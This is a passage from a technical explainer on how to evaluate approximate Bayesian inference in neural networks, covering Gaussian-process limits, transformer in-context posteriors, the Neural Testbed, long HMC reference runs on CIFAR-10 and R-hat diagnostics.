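The posterior of an ordinary network has no formula, but Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a network with one hidden layer becomes much simpler as the width of that layer approaches infinity. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended his result to deep networks.

A network's output is a bias plus a sum over hidden units, each of which contributes its activation times a weight. Suppose the prior draws the N weights independently, with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as N grows, and the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, so it depends only on its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. For a deep network, one computes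 the kernel layer by layer:

K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))]

Here φ is the activation function, σ_b² is the prior variance of the biases, and the expectation is over Gaussian values z(x) and z(x′) whose covariances come from the layer below. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) states that the weights must be independent and have finite variance under the prior. Priors with infinite variance lead to a different family of processes.

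Once the kernel is known, inference is linear algebra. For training inputs with targets t and Gaussian noise of variance σ², the exact posterior for the function's value at a new input x* has

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ t

variance = K(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k* is the vector of kernel values between x* and each training input. The second term of the variance is the part of the prior variance that the data remove.

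With a single noise-free training point and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance at x* is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the prior correlation between the outputs at the training input and x*. Suppose these inputs have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, and the network has ReLU activations and no biases. The recursion gives ρ = 0.61 for one hidden layer and 0.74 for three, so the posterior variances are 0.63 and 0.46 respectively. As with the two analysts and their coin, both answers are exact and differ only because of the prior, which here includes the number of layers.

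The targets appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance. For a fixed kernel, the exact posterior therefore has the same variance whether the targets follow a smooth pattern or look random.

The formulas are exact only for regression with Gaussian noise, so Lee and colleagues handled image classification by treating class labels as numbers to predict. Evaluating the formulas directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, which limits these reference posteriors to small datasets.

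### A panel labelled "ground truth"

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used this limit as a reference in a curve-fitting comparison. They took six points from the curve y = x sin(5x), with x between −0.8 and 0.8, and plotted the predictions and uncertainty bands of several methods. The panel labelled "ground truth" shows the posterior of the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, not the curve that generated the points. The other panels show networks with 100 hidden units.

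Pearce and colleagues judged by eye that HMC and anchored ensembling, the method they propose, closely resemble the reference. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference fail to capture how uncertainty grows in the gaps between data points, which they attribute to these methods ignoring correlations between weights.

Neural networks are often trained with a penalty that pulls their weights towards zero. In anchored ensembling, Pearce and colleagues instead pull each network's weights towards its own anchor, which they draw separately from the prior. Weights that don't affect the fit stay at their anchors, so their spread across the ensemble equals the prior's. Where the data do constrain the weights, the spread is generally too small. In a Gaussian approximation with a prior variance of 1, a weight whose exact posterior variance is 0.5 has a variance of only 0.25 across the ensemble. This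 error disappears for weights that the data don't constrain and for weights that are perfectly correlated. Pearce and colleagues argue that both cases are common enough in wide networks to explain the close match.

They also measured the match on the Boston housing dataset, using networks 4 to 1,024 units wide and ensembles of 3 to 40 networks. The KL divergence between the ensemble's predictions and those of the Gaussian process fell as width or ensemble size grew, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units. That difference could come from finite width, the method's own bias, or both.

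A close match to this reference doesn't guarantee better predictions. Pearce and colleagues also compared average log loss on held-out data from standard regression datasets. Lower log loss is better, and it can be negative because probability densities can exceed 1.

| Dataset | Gaussian process, ReLU | Gaussian process, sigmoid-shaped activation | Anchored ensemble, 10 networks of 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
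| Boston | 2.45 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Energy | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Naval | −10.05 | −9.66 | −7.29 |
| Yacht | 0.49 | 1.50 | 0.18 |

On Energy and Yacht, an approximate ensemble of small networks predicted better than either exact posterior. The two exact posteriors differ by a full unit on Yacht. Ranking methods by their distance from the ReLU process would have penalized the ensemble on both datasets despite its better predictions.

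### Why a network that learns features need not match

A Gaussian process measures how similar inputs are with a fixed kernel, which depends on settings such as depth and activation function but not on the labels. Training a finite-width network, by contrast, can change its hidden layers so that they map images with the same label close together. Researchers call this feature learning or representation learning.

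*Why bigger is not always better* (2019) compared finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The internal representation of a trained residual network differed greatly from that of the corresponding infinite network and was much closer to the similarities between the labels.

*A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) explains how the limit removes this ability. The log posterior for the similarities within a hidden layer contains prior terms that grow with the layer's width and a likelihood term that does not, so the prior terms dominate as the width goes to infinity. To fix this, the paper increases the number of outputs along with the width, so that the likelihood term grows too. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves, for the limits it studies, that feature learning is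 incompatible with the Gaussian-process limit. It also shows that in limits with a fixed kernel, pretraining on one task does not improve performance on another.

A second mismatch affects ensembles even at infinite width. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) explains that networks trained by gradient descent also converge to a Gaussian process in this limit, but with a different kernel. An infinite ensemble of these networks therefore has an exact predictive distribution that differs from the Bayesian posterior under the original kernel. A gap between an ordinary deep ensemble and the "ground truth" panel may reflect this difference instead of poor inference.

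Evidence is mixed on how well the infinite-width limit works as a predictive model. Lee and colleagues found that fully connected networks improved on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 as they grew wider and more like the Gaussian process, but that the Gaussian process typically still outperformed them. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that the limit is often the less powerful model, citing analytical results in which finite networks do better. The Gaussian process remains a good check on whether a method can approximate a posterior under a particular prior, but it is a poor standard for a convolutional network whose accuracy depends on learned features.

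### Transformers on tasks with closed-form posteriors

The exact posterior can also be computed for some tasks where the network learns from examples within its input. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". Each sequence comes from a newly drawn rule, and there are too many possible rules to memorize.

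In one task, the rule is a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, drawn from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings. The transformer sees some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of a new symbol. After k − 1 pairs, the exact posterior is uniform over the 21 − k unused partners, so its entropy is log₂(21 − k) bits. The entropy starts at 4.32 bits, falls by 0.07 bits after the first pair, and reaches 1 bit when two candidates remain.

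A harder task uses a hidden Markov model that moves at random between five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. Each sequence starts with the transition and emission probabilities. The forward algorithm, a standard recursion, uses them to compute the exact probabilities after each symbol. In a third task, the transformer sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three Gaussian weights and predicts the output at a new input.

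Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the average absolute difference between the entropy of the model's prediction and the exact entropy. They also trained feedforward networks of similar size, which receive the whole sequence at once but have no attention mechanism.

| Task | Measure | Transformer | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping | Entropy error (bits) | 0.003 | 1.85 |
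| Hidden Markov model, 20 steps | Entropy error (bits) | 0.000075 | 0.409 |
| Hidden Markov model, 50 steps | Entropy error (bits) | 0.029 | 0.402 |
| Linear regression | KL divergence (nats) | 0.034 | 0.22 |

The transformer for the hidden Markov model was trained only on sequences of 20 steps, so its small error at 50 steps suggests that it learned something close to the recursion. The lowest figure in the table isn't typical. When Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits at 20 steps, while Mamba, a recurrent model, had an error of 0.024 bits.

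Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, since a model can spread its probability over the right number of candidates but choose the wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018 for the hidden Markov model. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence that small allows a distance of at most 0.0074, so at least one figure must be wrong or follow a different definition. The errors are small either way, but the inconsistency weakens the claim of near machine precision.

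The result concerns the transformer's predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim a posterior over its weights. The unknown quantity is the rule behind the current sequence. Training with log loss on many random rules rewards the transformer for outputting the true label probabilities given the sequence so far, which form the posterior predictive distribution. An evaluator can therefore check whether a single network's output reflects the correct amount of uncertainty about the rule, but not whether an ensemble of such networks would disagree by the right amount.

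The same principle underlies models such as TabPFN, a transformer that trains on many synthetic tables and then makes predictions on real ones. With enough training data and capacity, a network trained on draws from a prior approximates Bayesian inference under that prior. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when real data don't come from the prior in one statistical problem, estimating the rates behind n counts when the distribution of the rates is unknown. It proves that a simple, broad training prior gives an average excess squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/n, whatever the true distribution of rates on a bounded range. The posterior concentrates around the truth as the counts accumulate. The proof covers the exact Bayes estimator, and numerical checks in the paper show that a transformer comes close to it.

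This is encouraging, but the unknown in that problem is a distribution over a single number. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for photographs or natural text. In the wind tunnels, the test rules also come from exactly the distribution that generated the training rules, so the network is never tested with a wrong prior. Agarwal and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that failure in so simple a setting would rule out exact inference in natural language, because they acknowledge that different training might remove some of the failures they observed. They leave open whether large language models use similar mechanisms.

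### The Neural Testbed

The Neural Testbed, the source of the earlier two-coin example, scores methods for which no one can compute the exact posterior. Osband and colleagues generate each problem with a random network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and two possible labels. They divide the network's outputs by a "temperature" of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 before converting them into probabilities. Nearly every label is predictable at a low temperature, and the labels become noisier as the temperature rises. Training sets range from 1 to 1,000 examples.

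The score estimates the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to a method's predictions, for either one label or ten labels together:

1. Draw the weights of a random network, which fixes p*(y|x) at every input.
2. Draw training inputs from a Gaussian distribution and labels from p*, then train the method on them.
3. Draw one or ten new inputs and their labels in the same way.
4. Multiply the true probabilities of these labels to get p.
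5. Draw 1,000 models from the method, such as random dropout masks or members of an ensemble. For each model, multiply the probabilities it gives to the labels, and average the products to get p̂.
6. Record log(p/p̂), and average it over 1,000 sets of test inputs and ten random networks for each setting.

In step 5, multiplying before averaging preserves the dependence between labels, as in the Bayesian joint predictions described earlier.

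Exact Bayesian inference would get the best possible average score, because the random networks in step 1 are draws from a known prior. It would still score above zero, since limited training data doesn't fully determine p*. The procedure never computes a posterior, and the lowest achievable score is unknown, so the Testbed can rank methods but can't measure how far the best one is from exact inference.

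Osband and colleagues tuned all the methods with a combination of the two scores.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | KL, one label | KL, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
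| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single labels, only stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo stands out. On ten labels, it and two other methods do much better than the rest, while an ordinary deep ensemble is barely better than a single network. The ranking by calibration error is almost the reverse of the ranking on ten labels, with a Spearman correlation of −0.90. An evaluator who relied on calibration error would have chosen the single network, although the errors are so close that their order may be mostly noise.

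The gaps between the plain network, the ensemble and dropout are also too small to interpret. Because a single network treats labels as independent, its expected score on ten labels is exactly ten times its score on one, or 1.29. The reported 1.367 is about 6% higher, presumably because of simulation noise. That discrepancy is larger than any difference among the three methods, although comparing them on the same random problems should cancel some of the noise.

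The two ensembles in the table differ mainly in their prior functions. Each member of the improved ensemble is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the members' predictions agree near the data, but the random networks keep them different elsewhere. Osband and colleagues plotted an example in which ensemble members without the random networks had similar decision boundaries. Prior functions helped most when there were few training examples, and the benefit grew with the number of labels predicted together. The hypermodel, which generates a network's weights from a random input, also includes a random prior function here. Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo scored best but took orders of magnitude more computation than the competitive alternatives.

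### From predictions to decisions

Osband and colleagues also tested whether joint predictions matter for decisions. They used bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of a fixed set of actions and sees only the reward for that action. A random network determined the rewards of 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. At every step, the learner drew one model from its method's distribution and took the action that looked best under that model. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, works only if the models disagree about untried actions, since otherwise the learner never explores them.

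A method's joint score on ten labels correlated strongly with the reward it lost over 50,000 steps, relative to always taking the best action. Lost reward didn't correlate significantly with the single-label score. This is good evidence that the joint score measures something useful that the single-label score misses, but it comes from only six methods, because stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo was too slow to include. Their ten-label scores fall into two clusters, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two methods with prior functions and the four without. Thompson sampling also depends directly on the spread between models, and other ways of choosing actions might depend on it less.

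### Finding informative test inputs in many dimensions

Scoring ten random inputs together works in two dimensions because some are likely to be close together, so one input's label helps predict another's. In many dimensions, random inputs are nearly always far apart. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain the problem with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

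Suppose the bag holds 1,000 coins and the evaluator tosses ten chosen at random, with replacement. The chance that any coin appears twice is about 4%. A forecaster who always predicts independent 50-50 tosses, and so never learns about any coin, has an average loss only 0.004 bits higher than one who reasons correctly. Tossing many more coins would help tell the two apart, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the inputs. In a logistic regression with five inputs, even 10,000 test points weren't enough to give an uninformed forecaster twice the score of an optimal one (lower is better).

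Osband and colleagues propose dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and fills all ten places with random repeats of those two. In the bag of coins, this raises the average gap between the forecasters from 0.004 to 1.1 bits. If only one input were repeated, a forecaster who believes that all coins share the same unknown bias would get a perfect score, despite being useless for choosing between coins. With two inputs, the evaluator also penalizes false connections between unrelated labels.

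In the logistic regression, ten dyadic test points separated the optimal forecaster from the others even in high dimensions. The same approach can be applied to real datasets. Osband and colleagues again found there that tuned methods perform similarly on single labels but differ in their joint predictions, and that Testbed results predicted these differences well. They call dyadic sampling a heuristic because one could design a method that does well on pairs of inputs but badly on larger sets.

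### When the generator resembles the tested networks

The plain network in the Testbed has the same architecture as the networks that generate the problems. Osband and colleagues suggest that this match may be one reason single-label scores differ so little between methods, unlike on other datasets. Some methods also use information that would be unavailable with real data. The improved ensemble's prior functions are drawn from exactly the process that generates the problems, and their scale depends on the true temperature.

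The improved ensemble therefore outperforms the ordinary one partly because it has a prior and partly because that prior is correct. Providing the correct prior is reasonable for testing inference alone, but the ordinary ensemble has no way to use it. We can't tell from the table how much of the improvement would remain with a poor prior.

Osband and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the generator by changing its activation function and varying the width of its hidden layers from 5 to 100 units. Scores for joint predictions of ten labels remained highly correlated across these versions. Scores for single labels were much less stable and could be negatively correlated between dissimilar generators. The stability of the joint scores makes the joint ranking more credible, but every version was a small, fully connected network with random weights. Random weights produce functions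 without the edges, textures and objects that make photographs predictable, so a method whose prior suits such functions may have no advantage on photographs.

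## Long Monte Carlo runs as the reference posterior

No formula gives the posterior of a finite network that learns features, but an evaluator with enough computing power can try to sample from it, usually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The evaluator uses the average prediction of many sampled networks as the reference and measures how far the predictions of a method that needs less computation are from it.

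### How HMC draws a sample

HMC treats the network's weights w as the position of a particle on a landscape of height −f(w), where

f(w) = log p(D|w) + log p(w)

is the log posterior up to the constant log p(D), which sampling doesn't need. Probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum m from a standard Gaussian, with one component for each weight.
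2. Simulate the particle's motion with a series of "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to the momentum, adds Δm to the weights, and adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to the momentum again, using the slope at the new position.
3. Accept the final weights w′ with probability min{1, exp[f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²]}, where m′ is the final momentum. Otherwise, stay at w and count it as a sample again.

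The exponent in step 3 is the particle's loss of total energy. Real motion conserves energy, so HMC would accept every endpoint of a perfect simulation. For example, suppose a single weight has a standard Gaussian posterior and starts at w = 0 with momentum 1. A leapfrog step of size 0.5 moves the weight to 0.5 and raises the energy from 0.5 to 0.508, so HMC accepts it with probability 0.99. A step of size 1.5 raises the energy to 1.133, which reduces the acceptance probability to 0.53.

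If the current weights are a draw from the posterior, so are the next ones. But a run has to start from weights that are not such a draw, and it produces only finitely many samples. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) divides a sampler's error into three parts: initialization error from the starting point, discretization error from the finite step size, and Monte Carlo error from the limited number of samples. Step 3 eliminates the discretization error, but the other two disappear only as the run becomes infinitely long.

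A long Monte Carlo run can fail to converge to the posterior even in one dimension. Suppose a weight's posterior has two equal peaks, at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a particle at one peak needs an energy of about 49 to cross to the other, and fewer than one iteration in 10²¹ would give it that much. Any practical run would stay at one peak, and its samples would be indistinguishable from samples of a posterior with only that peak.

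### Sixty million epochs on CIFAR-10

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied HMC to a 20-layer residual network, a common type of image classifier. They split 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images across 512 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips, with 80 images per chip. They computed every gradient on all of these images, because the noise in gradients from small random batches changes the distribution the sampler converges to.

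The stated model differs a little from the network people normally train. Izmailov and colleagues removed batch normalization, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on the others in its batch, and they didn't randomly alter the training images. They gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5, which they chose based on accuracy on validation data. The reference is therefore the posterior of a model selected partly for its predictions.

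They chose the length of each simulated trajectory by considering a posterior that is Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction. Each weight would then oscillate like a pendulum with period 2πα, and after a quarter of a period its value would be α times its initial momentum. HMC draws that momentum at random, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. They therefore recommend a length of πα/2, with α taken from the prior. For a prior variance of 1/5, this is 0.7025, which takes 70,248 leapfrog steps of size 0.00001. A real posterior isn't such a Gaussian, but most weights in their samples had about the same spread as under the prior.

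Larger steps would have required less computation but led to more rejections. In trial runs, the average acceptance probability was 72% at the chosen step size, 46% at five times that size and 12.5% at fifty times.

Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The 870 iterations required about 61 million gradients over the whole training set, equivalent to more than 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. By comparison, an ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000 epochs. They wanted the most accurate posterior they could get, however much computation it took, and do not propose HMC as a practical method. They released the samples for others to use.

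### Agreement and total variation

They measured closeness to HMC in two ways. Agreement is the fraction of test images for which a method and HMC give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when no class gets positive probability from both.

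The two measures can favour different methods, as in this example with one image and three classes.

| Prediction | Cat | Fox | Dog | Same top class as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Method B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | No | 0.15 |

Method A predicts the same class as HMC but is far too confident. Method B nearly reproduces HMC's uncertainty, but it doesn't count as agreeing because its most probable class is different.

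The comparison covered a single network, a deep ensemble, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and four stochastic-gradient samplers. The basic sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and stochastic-gradient HMC (SGHMC) adds momentum. The third sampler is SGHMC with a step size that repeatedly rises and falls, and the fourth also rescales the steps for each weight (preconditioning). Izmailov and colleagues tested all the methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images with 16 kinds of corruption.

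| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images (%) | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 79.0 | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 | 79.7 | 0.205 |
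| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 72.0 | 0.334 |

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented as a non-Bayesian alternative, came closer to the Bayesian reference than variational inference did. On ordinary images, the ensemble's total variation from the HMC reference was 0.115, slightly worse than 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC, although Izmailov and colleagues say in their text that ensembles did better than both. On corrupted images, the ensemble had higher agreement with HMC than either method, but HMC's own accuracy on those images is poor.

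On ordinary images, agreement with HMC before rounding ranks the seven approximate methods in the same order as accuracy. Total variation distance from HMC gives the same order, except that the ensemble and preconditioned SGHMC swap places. On this test set, then, using HMC as the reference hardly changed the ranking by accuracy. On calibration, the ensemble and variational inference did best, but SGLD and preconditioned SGHMC came closer to HMC's own calibration curve, which was underconfident. Variational inference would therefore rank near the top if judged only by calibration, but second to last if judged by distance from HMC.

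Some of the distance may not reflect the quality of inference. Even 50 exact draws from the posterior wouldn't reproduce its mean perfectly. Izmailov and colleagues found test images for which the HMC samples alternate between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. If the samples split evenly between two classes like this, the mean of 50 independent draws would be off by 0.056 on average. The ensemble's weight penalty also corresponds, under the usual conversion, to a prior variance of 1/10 instead of 1/5, so its members were optimizing a slightly different posterior.

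### Good likelihood, wrong spread

Test scores can't always replace an HMC reference, even if accuracy sometimes ranks methods in nearly the same order. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) built problems where test scores fail as a substitute. They kept the problems simple enough to plot and compared ten methods with HMC runs of 50,000 iterations.

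The first is a regression problem in which noisy points follow the curve y = 0.1x³. The training inputs lie between −4 and −1 and between 1 and 4, leaving a gap from −1 to 1. The network's prior allows functions that vary widely across the gap, so the HMC predictions have a wide band there. Probabilistic backpropagation, one of the approximate methods, gave the same average prediction with a much narrower band. Its test log-likelihood (negative log loss, so higher is better) was −0.25, against −0.42 for HMC.

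The narrower band scored better because the true curve happened to run through the middle of it. Suppose observations scatter around a correct average prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecaster who states 0.5 gets an expected log-likelihood of −0.73, while one who states 1 gets −1.04. If the prior and data imply 1, the second forecaster has done the inference correctly despite the lower score. Yao and colleagues describe relying on such scores as confusing the quality of the model with the quality of the inference.

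Their second regression problem has a curve that suits the prior better and only two training points in the middle region. The next table gives the test log-likelihood, the share of test observations inside each method's 95% intervals, and the average width of those intervals.

| Method | Test log-likelihood | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | −1.27 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
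| SGLD | −3.60 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| Dropout | −5.99 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Deep ensemble | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Variational inference | −41.12 | 0.46 | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −106.78 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

Probabilistic backpropagation, which had beaten HMC, now ranked last. The scores now separate the worst approximations from the reference but are still misleading in some cases. SGHMC scored slightly better than HMC, a difference within the reported error, even though its intervals were 46% wider. Dropout scored better than the ensemble, although its intervals were wider and contained far fewer of the observations. Interval width alone is no more reliable, since variational inference almost matched HMC's width but predicted much less accurately.

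Yao and colleagues judged SGHMC the closest to HMC overall and found that SGLD drastically underestimated uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost equally close to HMC, and SGLD was slightly underconfident by comparison. How two samplers rank against an HMC reference can evidently depend on the network, the data and the tuning.

### A competition to match HMC

In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a competition to approximate HMC. The organizers ran HMC on hundreds of TPUs and scored each entry by how closely its predictions matched this reference. According to *NeurIPS BDL competition* (2021), the event's web page, a light track used only CIFAR-10, while an extended track added retinal scans, other medical images and regression problems. Entrants had to use a prescribed architecture for each dataset, since a different network would have a different posterior.

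*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports on a competition with hundreds of submissions, in which all the winning entries used approximations with several peaks. A team led by Thomas Möllenhoff took first prize. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) identifies the winning method as an early version of its own variational algorithm, run as a mixture of several models. Izmailov and colleagues had found that a single variational Gaussian matched HMC poorly. The competition used different networks from theirs, so the results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that the main weakness was the single peak, not the variational approach.

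A high score in such a competition means that predictions resemble a particular set of HMC samples, including whatever errors those samples contain.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

The standard check for such errors is to run several chains and see whether they sample the same distribution. The R-hat statistic does this for one quantity at a time, such as a single weight or the predicted probability of "cat" for one image. With M chains of N samples each, let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B/N be the variance of the M chain averages. Then

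V = W(N − 1)/N + B/N

R-hat = (V/W)(M + 1)/M − (N − 1)/(MN)

V estimates the variance of all the samples together. If the chains sample the same distribution, V is about equal to W and R-hat is close to 1. If the chains are stuck in different regions, their averages differ by more than the spread within each chain would explain, and R-hat rises. Evaluators commonly accept values below 1.1, though stricter ones use 1.01.

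Chains can pass the R-hat threshold of 1.1 and still differ by amounts that matter when comparing methods by total variation. Suppose the probability of "cat" has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each of three chains of 240 samples. If the chain averages are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, R-hat is 1.08 and the chains pass. If the averages are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, R-hat is 1.75 and the chains fail. The highest and lowest averages in the passing example differ by 0.10, which is about as large as the gap of 0.099 for the best approximate method on CIFAR-10.

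Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every predicted probability on the CIFAR-10 test set, and 91% of the values were below 1.1. On the IMDB film reviews, which they classified with a different network, the figure was 98%. R-hat was also low for most of the weights, but enough weights had very large values to make it clear that the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

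### Is agreement in predictions enough?

Izmailov and colleagues argue that predictions matter most, because people use a network for its outputs. Large R-hat values for weights may be harmless, because chains around two peaks that differ only by an exchange of hidden units would make the same predictions with different weights. They also give other evidence that the chains had converged well enough. Accuracy stopped rising after about 50 iterations. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. In a one-dimensional regression problem, two separate chains gave almost identical predictions and uncertainty bands.

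They acknowledge that nobody can rule out an undiscovered region containing most of the posterior mass. But their statement that they found no evidence of poor mixing in predictions is too strong, because 9% of CIFAR-10 probabilities failed the usual threshold and the HMC chains disagreed. One chain chose a different class from the other two for 6% of ordinary test images and 14% of corrupted ones, and total variation between the chains rose from 0.074 to 0.133 under corruption. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, since each chain has only 240 samples, which are correlated. Still, the reference is least repeatable on unfamiliar inputs, where researchers most want to evaluate epistemic uncertainty.

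Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, reject both versions of the check. They consider R-hat for weights uninformative, because many different weight settings give the same function, and they warn that diagnostics based on predictions can encourage a misleading uniformity. This could happen because any weights with a high posterior probability must fit the training labels, so chains in quite different regions will make similar predictions near the training data. They may still differ on inputs that the evaluator didn't test. Sommer and Rügamer consider better convergence checks for Bayesian networks an open problem.

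Chains that start from similar points can agree without having found the whole posterior. In the two-peak example, chains that all started near 10 would pass every check and miss half of it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes HMC runs on networks of up to nine hidden layers in which every chain started at the optimum of a variational approximation, to help it find a peak quickly. Starting the chains this way makes their agreement weaker evidence that they have found everything, and the resulting reference might favour variational methods. The paper also cautions that its samples may be slightly less reliable for deeper networks.

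If the chains disagree, that is good evidence against the reference, but agreement only shows that they match on the quantities compared. Simulation-based calibration, which draws the true parameters from the prior, can test the sampler without assuming any reference run is correct.

### Cheaper samplers and what they give up

Recent work has greatly reduced the computation needed for sampling. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues propose the Microcanonical Langevin Ensemble (MILE), which trains a deep ensemble and then starts one chain from each member. The sampler moves through the weights at constant speed, so the gradient and a small amount of noise change only its direction. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two gradients per step, so the total is predictable at 120,000 gradients. The competing method starts from the same kind of ensemble but uses the No-U-Turn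 Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory length and often needs around a million gradients per chain.

Sommer and colleagues tested small networks with two hidden layers on six standard regression datasets. They measured the average log predictive density on held-out data (higher is better) and the extra time that sampling took. Three of the datasets show the range of speedups.

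| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS | MILE | Minutes, NUTS | Minutes, MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

MILE was about eight or nine times faster on the two larger datasets and predicted at least as well. Part of its speed comes from dropping the accept-or-reject step. Sommer and colleagues explain that errors in the simulated energy add up across the weights, so a sampler that rejects bad proposals must take smaller steps as the network grows. MILE instead adjusts the step size to keep the average energy error per weight low. Sommer and colleagues argue that the remaining discretization error is smaller than the errors from initialization and from having too few samples.

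They call the result a compromise that biases the sampling distribution. To check mixing within a chain, they split it into four parts and compute R-hat as if each part were a separate chain. MILE improved on NUTS, but all the R-hat values remained clearly above 1.1. The evidence for MILE is therefore mostly its predictive performance, and Yao and colleagues showed that good predictions don't establish that a method has found the right posterior. MILE may well be the better choice for accurate forecasts, but these results don't justify replacing a long HMC run with it as the reference.

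Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, keep the accept-or-reject step and change the proposal. An ordinary random walk adds noise βz to the current weights w, where z is a standard Gaussian, which inflates their variance at every step. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson algorithm first shrinks the weights:

w′ = √(1 − β²) w + βz

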